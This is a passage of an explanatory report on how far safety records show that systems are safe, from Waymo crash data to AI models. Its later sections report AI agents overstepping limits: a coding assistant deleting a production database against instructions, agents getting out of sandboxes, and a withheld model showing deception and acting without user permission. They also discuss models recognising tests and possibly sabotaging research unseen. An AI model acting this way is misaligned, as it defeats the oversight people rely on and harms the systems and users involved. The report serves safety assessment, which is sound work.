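Waymo built that column from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the expected number of injury crashes by about 47 per cent, because people do not report 32 per cent of such crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

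The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, the federal regulator, while human drivers often reported nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

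That result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. If they had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 83 per cent higher than the human one. But they would have had to misjudge about 139 crashes for the two rates to be equal, which seems unlikely. In Waymo's later data, 41 per cent of reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile an hour. The number of reported crashes is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own. Waymo reported 797 in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

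Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS average covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the places its cars use most. An average that includes the suburbs is probably too low for a fleet that works in dense districts, but nobody can work out the right figure from the totals alone. Across all cities, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about 55 per cent below the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers, even with no correction for unreported injuries.

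### Objections to the human benchmark

Automatic emergency braking explains only part of the difference between Waymo's crash record and the average fleet's. Critics cited by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of sensors with a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of such braking. By Waymo's account, however, emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would remove only about an eighth of the total. Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, almost the same as its advantage over all cars.

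Another difficulty is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes. That is a good answer for the overall result, but it does not show how much safer a passenger is.

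Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the average human driver far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also say that a crash rate below the human average does not make a driverless service "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. But they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. A regulator needs it to decide whether the cars reduce harm, but to judge whether a particular crash was avoidable, the regulator would want to know what a sober, attentive driver could have done.

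### What the miles support for deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles. This rate is a fairer benchmark than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as a fleet's own record does. As a rough estimate, human drivers with 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles would have about six over 271.3 million miles.

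Waymo's count of three crashes with "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, so it contains at most three fatal crashes, unless a police report is missing. The exact number decides what the record shows:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate | Upper limit per 100 million miles, at 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 per cent | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 per cent | 1.7 |
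| 2 | 6.3 per cent | 2.3 |
| 3 | 15 per cent | 2.9 |

At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was fatally struck by a car that fled. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but both crashes count in the comparison because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault. With two fatal crashes, the upper limit on the fleet's rate at 95 per cent confidence is slightly above the human rate, so the record does not yet show at that level that the fleet is involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

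The benchmark may also be too high for the roads Waymo uses. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If human drivers have fewer fatal crashes on such streets, the expected number falls below six and the evidence becomes even weaker. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. If the simulations are accurate, they are useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but they cannot reveal new kinds that driverless cars might cause.

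### What the total mileage combines

The 271.3 million miles come from many software releases. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. If a single release had driven all 50 million without a crash causing serious injury or death, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of such crashes was at least 71 per cent lower than that of human drivers, who would have had about 10.5 over that distance. But human drivers would also have a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. To show with the same confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human rate, one release would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take eight months at the same pace.

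Waymo pools data from its software releases because smaller groups give less precise results, and it relies on its safety case to approve each new release. The pooled record is therefore better evidence about Waymo's approval process than about the release now on the road. If the process has approved a long series of good releases, the next is likely to be good too, but the process can still miss a new fault.

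The count also excludes freeways and contains almost no snow. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although the Arizona Daily Star found no Phoenix incidents linked to freeway construction in the federal data. Waymo was sensible not to rely on that clean record, because its cars had driven so few freeway miles.

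Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities, while the published comparison covers five areas. Early figures from a new city are hard to interpret. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent above that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. A rate based on so little data is too imprecise to judge safety by, whether high or low. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

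In difficult or unusual situations, a Waymo can request information from staff at a remote centre. The fleet's record therefore reflects the software and the staff together, much as the Therac-20's record reflected both its software and its hardware interlocks. The record applies to a larger fleet only if the staff can still answer in time.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably added to her injuries.

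Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, and moving out of traffic is a reasonable fallback in most collisions. The manoeuvre was dangerous only when someone was under the car. A test programme made up mostly of other collisions would have recorded a success in each of them.

Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles by then. In its recall of 950 cars the following month, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of driving five million miles without one was therefore

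e^(−5/10) ≈ 61 per cent at the higher rate, and e^(−5/100) ≈ 95 per cent at the lower

so a clean record was the likeliest result even with the fault present. Five million clean miles could only have shown, at 95 per cent confidence, that such collisions happened less than once in 1.7 million miles.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because of how the company had described the crash. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. Any record built from company reports depends on those reports being complete, and in this case video from the car showed what was missing.

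### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may cross the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and reasoned that, with so many miles driven, there had probably been similar incidents before. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars through a software update. By then, the district had recorded further violations after Waymo said it had improved the software.

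By then Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles, and its crash comparisons were excellent. They contained no information about this fault, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone does not crash. The share of such failures that appeared in the crash data was therefore close to zero. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, for example, twenty passes would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of producing an entry in the crash record.

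A better record would have shown how often the cars met a stopped school bus and how often they stopped for it. If cars illegally passed 20 of every 1,000 stopped buses, a sample of 149 encounters would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. Bus cameras revealed the problem because they recorded illegal passes whether or not anyone was injured.

The violations after the update show that a repair also needs its own test. After a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in 2026, causing minor injuries, the National Transportation Safety Board opened another investigation. One minor injury is little evidence of the fleet's injury rate, but investigators can find out whether the car approached a place full of children as cautiously as a careful driver would.

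### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in the road, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what the cars have detected. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff answered some late, and those cars waited for a reply.

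If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 asks for help once every ten hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests create 50 minutes of work an hour, almost enough to occupy one person. If a power cut makes every car ask once every three minutes, the fleet needs about 167 people. Waymo's earlier mileage had shown that its cars could deal with an isolated dark traffic signal and that its staff could handle ordinary requests, but not what would happen when the whole fleet needed help at once.

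A useful test would have been a drill, either simulated or with cars on closed roads, in which every car asked for help at once. More miles in normal conditions would not have tested that situation. The assessor could have used the drill's results to limit the number of cars per remote worker.

Mileage is the wrong unit of evidence for events that affect a whole fleet at once. A power cut affects every car in the city, so a thousand cars driving for one day count roughly as one day of observation. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Six years without a harmful fleet-wide event would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such events happen less than about once every two years. Even that overstates the evidence, because the fleet was small for most of those years.

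### Tesla and other fleets without a published record

Tesla began carrying passengers in its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company was also testing driverless vehicles. Miles with an employee on board are weaker evidence about driverless operation, because the employee may prevent crashes that would otherwise be recorded.

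Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, and no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, a crash count cannot be converted into a rate. The IIHS rate for human drivers is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so a company would need about two million driverless miles without an injury crash to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. This is a modest requirement for a large service, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met it until it publishes both its mileage and its injury crash count. Waymo's results cannot substitute for those of another company, whose sensors, software and roads may be quite different.

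Even Waymo's record is hard to monitor. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but calls for better federal data. Reading every crash description will not be practical for much larger fleets. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. These data would let researchers repeat the comparison quickly for each company.

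### Whether fewer injuries justify strange failures

Supporters of deployment argue that people should judge driverless cars by total harm. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, whose analysis of Waymo's data appears in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025), makes the case in terms of public health. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

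The argument holds even for failures as disturbing as Cruise's dragging collision. Cruise's most pessimistic estimate was one such collision in 10 million miles, or 0.1 per million. Waymo's benchmark for human crashes with serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles. A fleet with the Cruise fault and no other serious crashes would therefore have about half as many serious crashes as human drivers over the same distance. Rejecting it because its failures look bizarre would mean accepting the higher rate of more familiar crashes.

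But a fleet's overall record does not justify leaving a known fault in place. Cruise could correct its software with an update, so the choice was whether to run the cars with or without the fault. The same applies to school buses. A fleet that injures far fewer pedestrians overall could still increase the danger to children getting off a bus, and those children gain little from safer intersections elsewhere. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Infobae, argues that dashboards of aggregate data can serve as public relations that plays down such cases.

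Fleet-wide failures are a harder problem for supporters, because the crash totals barely measure them. Waymo estimated in its update on the first 170 million miles that its cars prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or 46 a year. If a single fault made all 4,000 cars behave dangerously at once, and one car in a hundred then seriously injured someone, 40 people would be seriously injured in a day. Six years without such an event cannot exclude a rate of one every two years, which would average 20 serious injuries a year and cancel almost half of the benefit. Nobody has shown that the risk is anywhere near this high, but the mileage does not show that it is lower. Expanding in stages and limiting how many cars receive a new release at once can reduce the damage.

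The benefit also depends on what the cars replace. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it. With an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, Waymo cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. That is unlikely for trips people would otherwise have driven, but the comparison with human drivers does not apply to trips they would have made by train or bus.

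The evidence on injuries is strong enough to justify Waymo's continued operation in the cities and conditions its record covers, and more people would probably be hurt if the service stopped. The evidence gives much less support for expanding quickly into snow, onto freeways or to fleets several times larger. A regulator can allow the service and still require the company to report illegal passes, blocked roads and delayed remote answers, because these can reveal a dangerous condition before it injures anyone.

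## General-purpose AI models as components

A driverless car has one job, so researchers can compare its record with that of human drivers on the same streets. People use a *large language model*, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, for many jobs, including drafting letters, summarising medical notes and writing software. Developers also build *agents* by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser or a company database, and letting it choose its own series of actions. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reviews it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

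### An open range of uses

Engineers can list the kinds of demand that a reactor shutdown function will face, but they can't do this for a language model, because users invent new uses after release and people give more capable models harder tasks. Attackers also change the operational profile, because someone who finds a request that produces dangerous output can send it again and share it. A condition that made up one query in a billion can therefore become common within a day.

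An agent also influences its own operational profile, because each action affects the inputs it receives next. A task that lasts hours is a long sequence of inputs and actions that has probably never occurred before, like the operating-system runs that Ladkin and Littlewood examined.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a model trained for long tasks inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Starting with a small group of users was sensible, but the new tests cover only the failures that this group encountered.

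### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

Suppose that a model produces some dangerous behaviour in one query in a million. Developers test it on 10,000 queries, and users then send 100 million from the same distribution. The chance that the tests miss the behaviour is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 99 per cent

and the expected number of occurrences in use is

10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 100

If a model fails on average once in a million queries, the chance that users see no failures in 100 million queries is e^(−100), effectively zero. By the failure-free bound, 10,000 clean tests show at 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which allows for up to 30,000 expected failures in those 100 million queries. To show at the same confidence that users should expect no more than one failure, the developers would need 300 million clean tests, three times the number of queries in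 use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, users would send 100 million in less than two and a half hours.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose a way to get more from each test. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. The method works as follows:

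1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000.
2. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each one, either from the probabilities that the model gives to a particular output or by generating many outputs.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
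5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would reach, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same number. In this invented example it halves each time:

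| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | forecast |

Testers who generated one output for each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, however, 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour in about a tenth of its outputs.

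Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, fitting a standard curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

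The researchers also forecast whether some system prompts (standing instructions that adapt a model to a task) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the model favour such an answer. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

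The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it does not solve the problem of an open range of uses. It also assumes that the sample reaches far enough into the extremes for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, but 100 million queries is 10,000 times larger than a sample of 10,000 tests. They think the line could be extended that far, but nobody has checked. The method also works only if the risk rises gradually from one query to the next. If a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, a sample without that phrase contains no trend to extend.

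### Whether an agent succeeds every time

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt each. Rabanser and colleagues had agents attempt every task five times, because an agent that completes 80 per cent of tasks might always succeed on the same four-fifths of them, or might have an 80 per cent chance on each. They score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on that task. The effect of *p* on five independent attempts is large:

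| Success rate on a task | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 96.9 per cent | 3.1 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 99.97 per cent | 32.8 per cent | 0.36 |
| 90 per cent | over 99.99 per cent | 59.0 per cent | 0.64 |
| 99 per cent | over 99.99 per cent | 95.1 per cent | 0.96 |

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate can nearly always do the task if someone checks its work and lets it retry. Without that checking, even the agent with an 80 per cent success rate succeeds on all five attempts only about a third of the time. A high consistency score does not show that an agent succeeds, since an agent that always fails scores 1. Estimating *p* from only five attempts also inflates the scores slightly, so an agent that succeeds at random half of the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

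The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled injected technical faults well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark.

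They report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. Recent models broke far fewer rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a customer's booking. But there were only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if an agent broke no rule in any of them, the 95 per cent upper limit on its violation rate would be 2.3 per cent, and higher if repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

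Severity is also hard to score. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so four minor violations count the same as one severe one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The weights span too narrow a range to represent that difference.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. A model's ability to tell testing from use is called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning included discussion of being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80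 per cent during training. Apollo researchers also found that similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training meant only to improve its capabilities.

Li and colleagues then showed 12 models 413 test transcripts mixed with 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would give a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. These figures measure how well models can tell the two kinds of transcript apart when asked directly. They depend on the wording of the question and on which model produced the real transcripts, so small differences between models mean little.

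The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). It gave models the role of a research assistant at an AI company and chances to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 36.3 per cent of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. When asked, however, the Opus preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the tests, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

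More realistic tests help to some extent. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, models could barely distinguish this simulation from real use, and the best model was right 62 per cent of the time. Models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests, because the task itself looked suspicious. If the same tasks were equally common in real use, models would be just as likely to classify the real ones as tests, and the tests would still be representative. But few people give today's models such high-stakes work, so the most important tests are the easiest for models to recognise.

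A model's recognition that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, and this changed safety-relevant behaviour. Recognising a test could make a model behave better, but it might also make the model behave worse because nothing in the test has real consequences.

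Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 2,000 are evidence about real use, so the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.15 per cent. If the model recognises every test that offers a chance to misbehave, none of those tests are evidence about real use. An assessor cannot make this correction without knowing which tests changed the model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's output referred so often to being tested.

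### Tests that reached real systems

Engineers can crash a simulated aircraft without hurting anyone, but two incidents in 2026 showed that tests of AI agents can reach systems outside the test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in September an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

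In both cases the testers relied on a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. That the agent cannot leave the sandbox is itself a safety claim, and past success is weak evidence for it. A more capable model may find a gap that earlier models missed, and a test of hacking skill exercises the same abilities an agent would need to escape. An escape that is rare in any single run also becomes likely over enough runs.

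Developers also have to guess which work to monitor most closely. OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the July breach came from a test. The company paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as people intend.

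Tests can still give good reasons to withhold a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to act without the user's permission. The possibility that the model recognised it was being tested does little to weaken that result, because the tests still showed that it can behave badly. Good behaviour in the same tests would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

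### Safety cases for training and use

If a test or a training run can cause harm, developers need a safety argument before they start it. OpenAI proposed guidelines for such arguments on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- *Alignment training*: developers remove tasks that reward cheating, and set limits on test recognition beyond which work must stop.
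- *Containment*: they strengthen sandboxes and have models from the training run attack them under controlled conditions.
- *Monitoring*: they keep tamper-proof records, watch agents live and pause a run automatically if an agent misbehaves.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi doubted that the measures would be enough but thought they would be a great improvement if fully carried out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, set out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI. A safety case has to cover a system's use,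 so an assessor needs more than an argument about training.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and monitoring most internal and external use of its advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may prevent or limit the harm. Like the old argument for backup channels, this argument is weaker if the layers can fail for the same reason. If alignment, the sandbox and the monitor each fail independently in one dangerous situation in 100, all three fail together in one in a million. But if one situation in 1,000 involves a flaw that defeats both the sandbox and the monitor, the figure rises to about 11 in a million, even if alignment remains independent of the other two.

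The AISI's claims are narrower. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, and they call this "initial evidence" about the Opus preview. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or might wait for a trigger that the tests did not include. An assessor can use such claims because they can see which scenarios the tests covered and what could still be wrong.

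OpenAI has since asked the whole industry to accept limits. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on how reliably they can monitor a model. Monitoring is a reasonable place to start because it can collect evidence from real use, where models recognizing that they are being tested is less of a problem.

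The simplest protection is to disconnect the model from the internet. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and engineers can check for that access far more easily than they can check a model's intentions. But an agent that handles refunds or repairs software cannot work in isolation. For some of these jobs, a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby propose is practical, because an agent's request to pay a refund or delete a file is much easier to interpret than a camera image. The guard can enforce a maximum refund or require a person's approval before any deletion. It is much less useful when the agent writes and runs its own code, because the guard would have to work out what that code will do.
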